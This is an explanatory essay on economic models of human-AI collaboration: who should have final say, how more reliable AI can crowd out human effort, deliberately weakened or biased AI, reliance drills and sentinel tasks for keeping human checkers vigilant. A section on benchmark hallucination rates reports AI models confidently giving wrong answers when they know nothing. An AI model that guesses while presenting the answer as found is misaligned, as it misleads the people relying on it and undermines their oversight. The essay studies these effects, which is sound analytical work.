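When the two sides disagree and the AI has the final say, the human may not gain. In the standing example, an AI with E = 0.3 reduces the firm's payoff from 72 to 65.3 and the manager's from 0.32 to about 0.28, because the AI overrules him so often. Both are worse off than with no AI, so the overall loss is clear without putting their payoffs on a common scale. If the manager decides, he always gains from a better AI, so whether the firm's small loss outweighs his gain again depends on the stakes.

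Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a related result in a model that does not involve authority. A worker's effort and the AI's help add up to the total input to a task, and the AI sometimes fails to deliver. If the failure rate stays fixed, a more proficient AI, one that contributes more when it works, can lower average output because the worker counts on help that does not always come. This happens when the return to extra input falls, and falls faster, as total input grows. In their basic model, an AI that always delivers also leads the worker to do less, but output still rises. Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings hold when the aim is overall welfare instead of output.

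### Measurements of people working with AI

The closest measurements of e and ε come from fact-checking, and none measures ε directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true, with or without seeing a probability from GPT-4o. Seeing it reduced three measures of effort by roughly a tenth, and participants spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%. Their accuracy still rose, from 68.9% to 72.3%. When the AI's probability was an uninformative 50%, they were right 62% of the time, as if they had known the answer in 24% of cases and guessed at random in the rest. With e at 0.24, harm under AI authority would require an ε above 3 even if α were 1. This is only a rough guide, because participants saw the AI's answer before they searched, whereas ε describes how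 people respond to an AI that has yet to report. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that whether AI assistance helped depended on how accurate people already were. On cases where the AI was unsure, showing raters its search results and evidence at first made them more accurate. After practice had raised their unaided accuracy across all cases from 75.1% to 82.7%, the same evidence no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. This is consistent with harm requiring a high e, but misplaced trust in the AI could produce the same pattern without any fall in effort.

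## Replacement, augmentation, unreliable and antagonistic AI

A firm that owns an AI must decide who has the final say and whether to pay for a better AI. Athey and colleagues combine these two choices into four types of AI. They define a better AI as one that is more reliable and less biased, where *bias* is a tendency to recommend something other than the owner's favourite project.

| Type | Final say | Reliability (E) | Human's congruence (α) | Response of effort | What the firm does |
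|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | Close to 1 | Matters little | Matters little | Improves the AI |
| Augmentation | Human | Fairly low | High | Weak | Improves the AI |
| Unreliable | AI | Could be fairly high | Low | Strong | Keeps E below what is feasible |
| Antagonistic | Human | Fairly low | High | Strong | Biases the AI against the human's tastes |

Athey and colleagues state these conditions in words, but the earlier formulas give numerical values for some of them. In the standing example, a small improvement in reliability helps the firm once E is above 0.2, and the manager should have the final say until E reaches 0.875. Judged by reliability alone, the AI is therefore the augmentation type when E is between 0.2 and 0.875, and the replacement type when E is higher.

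### The same software can replace or augment

In this classification, replacement AI and augmentation AI differ only in who decides, although the names suggest software that works alone and software that helps people. Suppose a hiring AI succeeds 80% of the time. In a branch where the manager's favourites are worth 90 to the firm, the manager should have the final say, so the AI augments him. In another branch, where the manager's favourites are worth only 80, the same AI should have the final say, which makes it a replacement AI. The firm would gain from a more reliable version in both branches.

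A truck whose AI prevails on the motorway and whose driver prevails at roadworks switches between the two types on a single trip.

A replacement AI does not necessarily put anyone out of work immediately. With E at 0.95, the manager still adds about 0.2 to the firm's payoff by finding someone when the AI cannot. But the model leaves out his wage, and few firms would pay him for so small a gain.

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), which quotes Athey at length, gives the example of software that ranks loan or job applications without deciding on them. The article warns that human biases then have more influence on the outcome.

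Some evidence from recruitment suggests that augmentation can work. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments on a platform where an AI interviewed applicants. In one, recruiters judged the same pool of candidates with or without a report on the AI interview. In the other, the AI interview was a required step in live hiring. Candidates shortlisted using the AI interview passed a later interview with a person 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The human interviewers did not know which method had produced the shortlist. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. The AI interview helped most with junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. It supplied facts that the résumés lacked, whereas the AI in the authority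 model looks for the same facts as the human and so makes the human's search less valuable.

### Holding an AI back

An unreliable AI has the final say, but the firm makes it less reliable than it could be so that the human keeps searching. Stanford HAI describes such an AI as making bad decisions "often enough to keep human coworkers on their toes", with people catching and correcting its errors. The formal model is narrower because the human can help only when the AI finds nothing.

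With a quadratic cost of effort, an unreliable AI is never the best choice, because the firm always does at least as well with either the most reliable AI available or none. It can be best if effort collapses at some point. Consider again the manager who either searches thoroughly, with an 80% chance of success, or does not search at all, and who gives up if an AI with the final say has an E above 0.5. The best AI available has an E of 0.7. If his favourite is worth 80 to the firm, its options are:

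- The AI decides at E = 0.7 and the manager does not search: 70
- The manager decides, with the AI at E = 0.7 as his fallback: 78
- The AI decides, but the firm limits it to E = 0.5: 82

Limiting the AI is best whenever α is between 0.5 and 0.9. The firm then values the manager's finds enough to want him to search, but not enough to let him overrule the AI. The firm also has to know the level of E at which he stops searching. If it set E at 0.55 by mistake, he would stop searching and the firm would get only 55.

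Aouad and colleagues give another reason for caution. In their model, AI can lower productivity in two ways, through its failures and through its effect on how workers develop skills. Planned failures could therefore lower productivity, which is the problem they are meant to solve.

The model also assumes that no harm results when neither the human nor the AI finds a project, but a truck moving at speed can cause harm if neither acts. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) cites a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software made no allowance for jaywalkers, and police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had been watching the road. A haulage firm that left gaps in its AI to keep drivers alert would be relying on every driver to respond that way.

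### How bias raises effort

An antagonistic AI works differently. It recommends projects that the human dislikes, which gives him a reason to find a better one himself.

An AI that knows the payoffs recommends the firm's favourite project with probability μ (mu). Otherwise it recommends a project worth ᾱB to the firm and β̄b to the human, where ᾱ (alpha-bar) is at most α and β̄ (beta-bar) is at most β. The AI's pick is worth [μβ + (1 − μ)β̄]b to the human on average.

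If the AI has the final say, its choice takes effect whenever it has one, and the human cannot prevent this by searching. His effort condition is still (1 − E)b = g′(e), so bias hurts the firm without bringing it any benefit.

If the human has the final say, he accepts the AI's pick only when he has found nothing himself. His effort condition becomes

b(1 − E[μβ + (1 − μ)β̄]) = g′(e).

More bias makes the fallback worse for him, so he searches harder. To see when this pays, let the AI recommend the other project in a small extra share δ (delta) of the cases in which it knows the payoffs, starting from no bias. With the cost of effort at e²/2:

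1. The human's effort rises by δE(β − β̄)b.
2. Each extra success brings the firm αB instead of the EB it could expect from the AI, a gain of (α − E)B.
3. The AI's pick goes ahead with probability (1 − e)E. In a share δ of those cases the firm now loses (1 − ᾱ)B.

The gain is larger than the loss when

(β − β̄)b(α − E) > (1 − e)(1 − ᾱ),

where e is his effort with an unbiased AI, (1 − βE)b. Bias therefore pays if the AI's alternative pick hurts the human a good deal and the firm only a little, and if the firm values his finds well above what the AI alone would bring.

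The working paper by Athey and colleagues gives the right-hand side as (1 − (1 − E)b)(1 − ᾱ)α. This expression uses the human's effort under AI authority, although the footnote concerns human authority, and it includes a factor of α that does not follow from the payoffs. In the running example, where E = 0.5 and ᾱ = 0.9, the correct condition holds if β̄ is below 0.375, but the printed one holds only if β̄ is below about 0.33.

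If a little bias pays, complete bias pays more, because the harder the human searches, the less often the AI's inferior pick goes ahead.

### The standing example with a biased AI

Suppose the manager has the final say, E is 0.5, and the AI always recommends an applicant worth 90 to the firm and 0.08 to the manager. Then ᾱ is 0.9 and β̄ is 0.1.

| | Unbiased AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.6 | 0.76 |
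| Firm's payoff from his choices | 54 | 68.4 |
| Firm's payoff from the AI's picks | 20 | 10.8 |
| Firm's total payoff | 74 | 79.2 |
| Manager's payoff after the cost of effort | 0.38 | 0.33 |

If the manager's effort had stayed at 0.6, the bias would have lowered the firm's payoff by 2. His extra effort adds 7.2, so the firm gains 5.2 overall. To gain as much by making an unbiased AI more reliable, the firm would have to raise the AI's E from 0.5 to about 0.67.

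The firm would gain from making this AI either more reliable or more biased, so the AI fits both the augmentation and the antagonistic type. Even after biasing it, the firm would want it to succeed as often as possible, since the firm's payoff is then 72 + 10.8E + 7.2E², which rises with E. Biasing the AI no longer benefits the firm once E is above about 0.82.

If the AI's pick is so unpleasant that the manager would rather hire nobody, he will hire nobody whenever his own search fails. The firm then gets 72, as if it had no AI.

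For the truck driver, an antagonistic AI might be a route planner whose default route takes a few minutes longer and avoids every place where he likes to stop. He could override it, but only after working out a route himself.

An AI can antagonise people without being biased in the everyday sense. If managers prefer applicants who look like them, an AI trained to be fair will recommend others. Stanford HAI suggests that the managers may then read every application to argue for the person they wanted. The article notes that this does not help an owner who wants to eliminate bias. If the managers' choice is worth only 40 to the firm, and an AI with E = 0.5 would bring it 50 on average, the managers' extra effort harms the firm.

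### What the AI learns from

Athey and colleagues briefly discuss training data. They expect a replacement AI to need repeated experiments, because a firm's existing data may not make it reliable enough. An augmentation AI also needs good data, but they think a firm could more easily accept records of past human decisions for it. A firm might skip extensive training for an unreliable AI, and for an antagonistic one it might collect data on outcomes people dislike.

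Training an AI on a manager's past decisions is questionable when his effort responds strongly to the AI. Those decisions are the cheapest data, but the AI may learn from them to recommend his own favourites. This is the opposite of an antagonistic AI, and it can lead him to search less. In the standing example at E = 0.5, his effort would fall to 0.4, because the AI would find the applicant he wants half the time without any work from him. The firm would get 63, compared with 74 with the unbiased AI and 72 with no AI.

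### Objections to a deliberately biased AI

The biased AI lowers the manager's payoff from 0.38 to 0.33, so he may quit, although Athey and colleagues assume that he never does. If he left and the firm could not replace him, the AI alone would bring in 45. About a 15% chance of this would cancel the firm's gain.

He may also stop reading the recommendations. After a failed search, turning to the biased AI is worth 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 to him, compared with 0.2 for the unbiased one. If the effort of reading its report outweighs that 0.04, he will ignore it and the firm will get 72, less than it would with an unbiased AI that he read. Agarwal and colleagues found that people in their fact-checking experiment already gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Such people might soon give up on an AI they knew was working against them.

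The bias raises the manager's effort only if he knows about it. If the firm hides it, his effort stays at 0.6 and the firm gets 72, so a secret bias loses money. But if the firm used an unbiased AI and convinced him that it was biased, he would choose an effort of 0.76 and the firm would gain, getting 80.4. He therefore has reason to doubt the firm when it announces a bias, unless he can see the bias in the recommendations.

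Collins suspects that praise for the better AI swayed Dell'Acqua's recruiters, and raises the possibility of describing a good AI to its users more modestly, without giving them false figures.

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) use the same term differently, to mean chatbots that are rude, critical or confrontational. They argue such systems can help people question their assumptions or build resilience, but only if users opt in, and suggest that the benefits come from the user being in control. The manager in the authority model has no such control, and he has no reason to consent to an AI that lowers his payoff unless the firm compensates him.

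Bias is also a wasteful way to make the fallback less attractive. Suppose the firm keeps its unbiased AI but makes it tedious to consult, which lowers the manager's payoff by 0.15 each time he turns to it after a failed search. Consulting the AI is then worth 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to him, and his effort is 0.75. The firm gets 67.5 from his choices and 12.5 from the AI's, a total of 80, and his payoff is about 0.331 instead of 0.329. Both do slightly better than with the biased AI, because the firm still gets its favourite whenever the AI's pick goes ahead. The tedium must not exceed 0.2, or he will stop consulting the AI.

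MIT Sloan describes an experiment with a milder form of friction. People used generative AI to write summaries of company profiles, and a tool highlighted parts of the text in different colours to draw attention to possible errors and omissions. The highlighting was meant to make users think before accepting the text, but not to slow them down much.

### Planted mistakes in practice

There appears to be no public record of an organisation making a working AI less reliable, or biasing it, to get more effort from its staff. The nearest case is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave some recruiters a weaker AI. The recruiters kept the final say, so it was not an unreliable AI in the sense of Athey and colleagues, and he did not slant its recommendations against their tastes. The weaker AI's advantage was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence,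 and it came almost entirely from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms design AI tools to keep people engaged, which need not mean making the tools less accurate.

Airport security has long used planted threats to keep screeners attentive. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that randomly showed baggage screeners fictional images of items such as guns and recorded their responses. Officials hoped this would make screeners more diligent. The system tests screeners without making any recommendation worse.

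Hunter and colleagues propose something similar for AI advice, called a *reliance drill*. An organisation secretly plants a mistake in the advice and checks whether the user notices. In their hypothetical example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error. The system could block outgoing email during the drill so that no patient received the mistake. A doctor who tried to send it would get a warning, and repeated failures could lead to training.

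Drills at that rate leave the AI almost as useful as before. Like ordinary monitoring, they encourage effort by catching a known lapse, whereas an antagonistic AI does so by making the human's fallback worse. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make employees anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining each drill to users afterwards, and they would never run one in live nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator even briefly is too dangerous.

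## If the human sees the AI's answer before working

In the model of Athey and colleagues, the human chooses how hard to search before he learns whether the AI has succeeded. A truck driver is in that position, because he has to watch the road before the AI meets something it cannot handle. But a recruiting manager can often look at the AI's pick before he opens any applications, because hiring software can return it in seconds. If he can also tell when the AI has failed, a more reliable AI no longer lowers the firm's payoff.

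### When the AI admits that it has found nothing

This case can be worked out from Athey and colleagues' payoffs, though they do not do so. Here the AI reports first, and everyone can see when it has found nothing.

After a failure, only the manager can still find a good applicant. Being informed is then worth the full b to him, whoever has the final say, and he searches until

b = g′(e).

E does not appear in this condition because, once the AI has failed, its success rate no longer matters to the human. We call this effort e₀.

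If the AI has the final say and succeeds, its pick goes ahead and he does not search. The firm's payoff is

EB + (1 − E)αe₀B.

This rises with E at the rate (1 − αe₀)B, which is positive because α is at most one and e₀ is below one.

If the manager has the final say and the AI succeeds, he already has an applicant worth βb to him. Finding his own favourite would add only (1 − β)b, so he searches until (1 − β)b = g′(e), at an effort of e₁. Whenever he finds his favourite, the firm gets αB instead of B. Its payoff is therefore

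E[1 − (1 − α)e₁]B + (1 − E)αe₀B.

This changes at the rate [1 − (1 − α)e₁ − αe₀]B. Since e₁ is never larger than e₀, the two subtracted terms add up to at most e₀, and the rate is again positive.

In the standing example, e₀ is 0.8 and e₁ is 0.4.

| Firm's payoff with E = 0.5 | AI decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manager searches before the AI reports | 68 | 74 |
| AI reports first | 86 | 84 |

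With a quadratic cost, the manager's average effort is still 0.4 if the AI decides and 0.6 if he does, but he now searches hardest when the AI has found nothing. Under AI authority, half of his discoveries used to be wasted because the AI had found its own candidate, and now none are. His payoff rises from 0.28 to 0.36 if the AI decides, and from 0.38 to 0.40 if he does.

The change of timing also reverses the advice on who should have the final say. When the manager worked before seeing the AI's answer, the firm gave him the final say because it made him search harder. Now, if he sees that the AI has failed, he searches equally hard whoever has the final say. If he sees that it has succeeded, having the final say only lets him replace the firm's favourite with his own. The AI should therefore have the final say however reliable it is, although in this example the advantage is never more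 than 4.

In this model, whatever the manager's cost-of-effort function, a firm is mistaken to hide the AI's result until he has finished his own search, in the hope of keeping him alert. With the result hidden, he searches less in the cases where the AI has failed and, if he has the final say, more in the cases where it has succeeded.

Waiting for the AI works only if there is still time to search afterwards. If starting late doubles the cost of any given effort, the manager's effort after a failure is 0.4, and the firm gets 68 under AI authority, the same as when he has to search in advance. For the truck driver, starting late may be impossible. The original timing also fits knowledge that takes months to build, such as a feel for which applicants do well in the job, because a manager cannot acquire it quickly after the software fails.

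### When the AI answers anyway

An AI that has found nothing may still produce an answer. Athey and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that reports are verifiable. Suppose instead that in a share *s* of its failures, the AI confidently names an applicant who is worth nothing to either side, and that the manager can discover this only by searching himself. If he knows E and s, the chance that an answer is right is

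r = E/[E + (1 − E)s].

When he has the final say and sees an answer, he can fall back on it, which is worth rβb to him on average. He searches until

(1 − rβ)b = g′(e).

A more reliable AI raises r, so the human searches less and crowding out occurs again. If the AI answers every time, s is 1 and r equals E. His condition is then the same as when he had to search in advance, because he learns nothing about whether the AI has succeeded from seeing an answer.

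If the AI has the final say and its pick stands even when it is worthless, the human has no reason to check it. If the firm lets him replace a pick that he can show to be worthless, searching benefits him only when the pick is wrong, and he searches until (1 − r)b = g′(e). When s = 1, this is also the original condition.

The firm's payoff now depends heavily on s. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an approximate measure of s.

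### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, gives 4 partial answers and declines 12, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

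In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high effort setting, had a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest at 8%. Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities, which correspond to E and 1 − s in the calculation.

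Rates can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and the 59% are not directly comparable. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that other tests encouraged guessing because they rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones.

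The measure only approximates s, because it counts an honest mistake as a guess and a lucky guess as knowledge. A model may also behave differently when it ranks applicants than when it recalls facts. The next table puts both rates into the standing example, with E at 0.5 in every row, to show how much the difference could matter.

| Share of failures hidden by an answer (s) | Chance an answer is right (r) | Firm's payoff, AI decides | Firm's payoff, manager decides |
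|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| 4% | 96% | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| 59% | 63% | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| 100% | 50% | 68.0 | 74.0 |

An AI that rarely guesses is almost as useful as one that never does. If only 59% of its answers are right, most of the benefit of seeing its answer first is lost, and the manager should again have the final say. It makes no difference who has the final say when 87.5% of the AI's answers are right. This threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to how often the AI's answers are right instead of how often it finds one. With E at 0.5, the AI should have the final say only if it guesses in at most one in seven of the cases where it fails to find an answer.

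A more reliable AI can again lower the firm's payoff. With s fixed at 59% and the AI deciding, the payoff falls from 72 to about 67 as E rises from zero to 0.22, and returns to 72 only when E reaches 0.48. With s at 4%, the payoff is back at 72 once E reaches 0.06.

If wrong answers are dangerous, the manager may stop relying on the AI. Suppose every wrong answer names the harmful applicant, whose hiring would leave him worse off by a little over 1.2. He then gains from accepting an unchecked answer only if the AI is right at least slightly more than 75% of the time. He would ignore an AI that is right 63% of the time and search as hard as he would without one. The AI would not crowd out his search, but the firm would get 72, the same as without an AI. This assumes that he knows how often the AI is wrong.

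### Correct advice on part of the question

So far the AI has found either everything or nothing. An AI that goes first and never makes a mistake can still lower the quality of decisions if it settles only part of the question. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who receives advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. They measure the quality of her decision by the payoff from her final action, and her own gain by that payoff minus the cost of investigating, which she bears herself. A hospital that sees which patients a doctor treats, but not how long she spent on them, cares about the quality of the decision.

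An investigation takes more effort the more it reduces the human's uncertainty. Most of the paper's examples measure uncertainty by *Shannon entropy*, which is zero when she is sure and highest when every possibility is equally likely.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions if there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill and healthy. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of costs. Suppose a doctor who starts out unsure keeps testing until the probability of illness is either 20% or 80%, and then acts. If the AI's advice first moves her to 30% or 70%, she still tests until she reaches 20% or 80%, so her decisions are as good as before. If the advice moves her to 10% or 90%, she runs no tests, but she is surer than her own tests would have made her.

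With three states, advice can change which differences are worth investigating. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who belongs to one of three types:

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |

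Leaving a patient untreated is worth zero. Without AI, the doctor investigates, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. When an AI identifies every severe case with certainty but gives no further information about the others, she treats the severe cases and stops investigating. The average value of her decisions falls 17.6%, to 0.300.

Severe patients gain 0.043 from the change, and the end of mistaken treatments adds 0.026. But low-risk patients lose 0.133, because the doctor no longer tests for them. The doctor's tests used to find severe patients, for whom treatment is worth 3, along with many low-risk ones. Once the AI has taken out the severe cases, one in three of the remaining patients is low-risk, so a perfect test would bring in 0.33 per patient but cost 0.64. Chen and colleagues check that no cheaper, less accurate test is worth its cost either.

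The doctor herself is better off. Her investigations used to cost 0.244 per patient, leaving her a net payoff of 0.120. She now has no investigation costs, and her net payoff is 0.300. With entropy costs, advice can never lower her net payoff. After hearing it, she could still run the investigation she had planned, which would cost no more on average because she has already learned some of what it would reveal. She changes her plan only if another gives her a higher net payoff. So if the quality of her decisions falls, her costs must fall by at least as much.

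The net gain depends on how the advice changes the cost of investigating. Chen and colleagues also give an example with the same treatment values but different advice, different shares of patients and a quadratic measure of uncertainty. In this example, the advice lowers the quality of decisions by 22.5% and the doctor's net payoff by 21.1%. With the quadratic measure, an investigation can cost more after the advice than before, so the doctor would be better off if she had never received it.

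The danger is smaller when the task is to sort cases into categories. With entropy costs, advice never lowers quality if every category matters equally or if there are only three. Chen and colleagues find that it can lower quality with four. In their example, a correct answer is worth 30 for a case in any of three serious categories and 5 for a routine case. Without AI, the decider sorts every case into a serious category, even though 62% are routine. When advice raises the chance that a case is routine to 70%, she files most such cases as routine and gives less attention to telling the serious ones apart. Quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, about 0.6%.

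Chen and colleagues show that here too, whenever some advice would lower the quality of decisions, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. In an example with a safe option, quality is 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with a rough indication, and 5.72 when the advice settles the question completely. Making advice easier to understand can also make decisions worse. In another example, a decider who can interpret the advice without effort makes decisions worth 3.47, compared with 3.71 when interpreting it takes so much effort that she ignores it.

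Chen and colleagues chose these numbers to produce a loss. They show that the losses in the two main examples persist when the numbers change slightly, but they don't show how often real decisions resemble those examples. The treatment example does give a reason to watch for an AI that takes over the cases that made a wider investigation worthwhile. A hospital would miss this problem if it judged the AI only by how well it detected severe illness.

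### Doing, delegating or checking

Many AI tools do the task themselves and leave a person to decide whether to check the result. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to an AI and pass on the result unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If he finds an error, he redoes the task. He can't tell whether the AI has failed until he checks, so he must choose based on how often it is right in general.

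In their main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time. Success is worth 8 to him and failure costs him 6. For the institution that employs him, success is worth 14 and failure costs 12, and it also bears 30% of the cost of his effort. Take a worker for whom doing the task costs 1 and who is hopeless at spotting the AI's errors. The model then gives these expected payoffs:

| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
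|---|---|---|
| Does the task himself | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Hands it to an AI that is right 65% of the time | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Hands it to an AI that is right 70% of the time | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the weaker AI, the human does the task himself. With the better one, he hands it over, because he saves 1 in effort and the extra failures lower his payoff by only 0.7. The better AI therefore reduces the institution's payoff from 7.2 to 6.2. If he had already been using the weaker AI, the improvement would have raised the institution's payoff by 1.3.

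This loss occurs only when the AI is right between about 68% and 74% of the time. Below that range, the AI makes no difference. At about 68%, he switches all his tasks to the AI at once, so quality drops suddenly. The institution is back to 7.2 at about 74%, and above that everyone gains. An institution that tested the AI in small steps could see no effect for a long time and then a sharp fall in quality.

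Huang and colleagues also find that getting better at checking can reduce quality. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the same worker does the task himself until his checking skill reaches about 0.35 on a scale from zero to one. Slightly above that, he gives the task to the AI and checks its answer. He catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the overall success rate is 74.3%, just below the 75% he achieved alone. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to about 7.05. Further improvement in his checking soon makes up for this loss, whereas the loss from unchecked work can be much larger. They also find that paying workers to check makes harmful delegation less common.

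The loss in this model arises because the worker has less at stake than the institution and bears more of the burden of effort. He always keeps the right to decide, and the AI never overrules him.

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an institution could apply it. A reading counted as correct only if it was right about all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician was right in 17 cases (44.7%) and the AI in 14 (36.8%). With the AI's help, she was right in 15 (39.5%) and took about a third less time. They infer that she caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, and the fitted model implies that she should work alone. But with so few cases, one or two different readings could have changed the conclusion.

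## Who pays for human effort and who gains from it

In the authority model, the manager earns a fixed wage, and how hard he searches affects nobody outside the firm. If the firm can pay him for effort, it may not need to give up the right to decide or weaken its AI. If his effort also benefits people outside the firm, the firm's payoff does not capture all the losses from a better AI.

### Buying effort with a bonus

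In Aghion and Tirole's model, a bonus leads the subordinate to search more and his superior to check less. When a manager works with an AI, a bonus still leads him to search more, but the AI's reliability does not depend on his pay.

To add a bonus to the standing example, we need a price for the manager's payoffs. Suppose that a payment he values at 1 costs the firm 20. The AI has the final say, E is 0.5, and the firm pays him a bonus he values at *w* each time it hires either his favourite or its own. He then searches until

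(1 − E)(b + w) = g′(e).

The best bonus for the firm is w = 0.85, which costs it 17 each time it pays. The bonus raises the manager's effort from 0.4 to 0.825 and the firm's payoff, after paying him, from 68 to 71.6. Giving him the final say without a bonus gives the firm 74. Adding the best bonus for a manager with the final say raises that only to 74.8.

The bonus is expensive because the firm also pays it when the AI finds the applicant. Of the 15.5 that the firm expects to pay, 8.5 is for applicants the AI finds. If the firm could pay him only for applicants he found after the AI had failed, he would search just as hard and the firm would get 80.1. These figures assume that the firm can't recover the bonus by cutting his salary.

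A more reliable AI makes the problem worse. The firm would need to offer a bonus of 3.2, or 64 in its own money, to keep his effort at 0.4 when E is 0.9. It would then pay about 60 per vacancy on average for finds that add only 3.6 to its payoff.

### Why checking a very good AI is expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found the same difficulty in paying people to oversee AI and named it the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then limit the AI's use, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI, even when people and AI would produce the best results together.

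A simple case shows why. An AI drafts each piece of work and gets it wrong with probability *p*. A worker who makes effort e catches a wrong draft with probability e, at a cost to himself of e²/2. The final version is right with probability 1 − p + pe, so extra effort improves it only at the rate p. If he gets a bonus R for each correct piece, he works until

pR = e.

The firm must therefore offer R = e/p. The table shows what the firm must offer to keep his effort at 0.5, though that effort costs him only 0.125 per piece.

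| AI's error rate (p) | Bonus per correct piece | Average pay per piece | Errors caught per 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 100 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

As the AI's error rate p falls, the firm pays more for human checks and catches fewer errors. Each caught error costs the firm 22.5 when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and almost 10,000 when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the lower rate, the firm would do better to stop paying for checks unless a mistake is extremely costly.

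If the firm does keep paying, the worker gains, because nearly all of his pay is *rent*, meaning pay beyond what compensates him for his effort. Colliard and Zhao, who study AI in finance, likewise find that better AI raises workers' rents, because projects succeed more often even when the worker shirks.

### Does the cost have to grow without limit?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. They also concluded that, for a worker who values every extra pound equally, the payment must grow at least as fast as log(1/p) under any pay rule based only on accuracy, including spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score. This growth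 is much slower, because each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount to the minimum payment, but it still has no upper limit.

The result depends on pay never being negative. If p is 1%, a fine of 50 for each wrong piece would motivate the worker as strongly as a bonus of 50 for each correct one. At an effort of 0.5, he would pay the fine on one piece in 200, an average of 0.25 per piece. The firm could cover the expected fines and his effort with a salary of 0.375 per piece, so its net cost would be 0.125. But few workers could afford a fine 400 times as large as the cost of their effort on one piece, and most would want extra pay for the risk.

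The proof of the general result also requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate, but a firm that knows p can choose a rule to suit it. Suppose p is 1% and the firm pays a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 pieces that are all correct. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.5 and earns the bonus about 61% of the time, so his average pay is about 0.5 per piece, compared with 49.75 under the simple bonus. With p at 0.1% and batches of 1,000, the average is still about 0.5.

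The cost therefore need not rise as the AI improves, as long as there is enough work to fill ever larger batches and the firm can eventually verify every piece. It would still rise for someone who checks only a few important decisions a year. A worker who dislikes risk would also want more pay to accept a 39% chance of earning nothing from a batch.

### Planting errors and paying for catches

Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel tasks*, in which the firm deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI answer when it already knows the right one. It pays a bonus for each one he corrects. If a share ρ (rho) of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is R, he works until

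ρR = e.

The AI's own error rate no longer matters. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10, his effort is 0.5 and his average pay is 0.25 per task. The firm also has to prepare the sentinels, which produce no new work.

The worker must not be able to recognise a sentinel before checking it. His effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely he thinks it is to be a sentinel, so if he thinks the chance is 1% instead of 5%, his effort falls to 0.1. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which look like its current ones, or altering correct answers in plausible ways. When the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, about 98% of the errors he finds will be planted, but he learns that an answer is wrong only after he has checked it.

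They estimate that sentinels, combined with a better choice of what to label, could cut the cost of labelling data by about 80% for an election survey and 70% for a protein dataset. These estimates come from simulations in which workers respond exactly as the formula predicts, so they don't show how real people would behave. Hunter and colleagues' reliance drills also use planted errors, but don't pay people for catching them.

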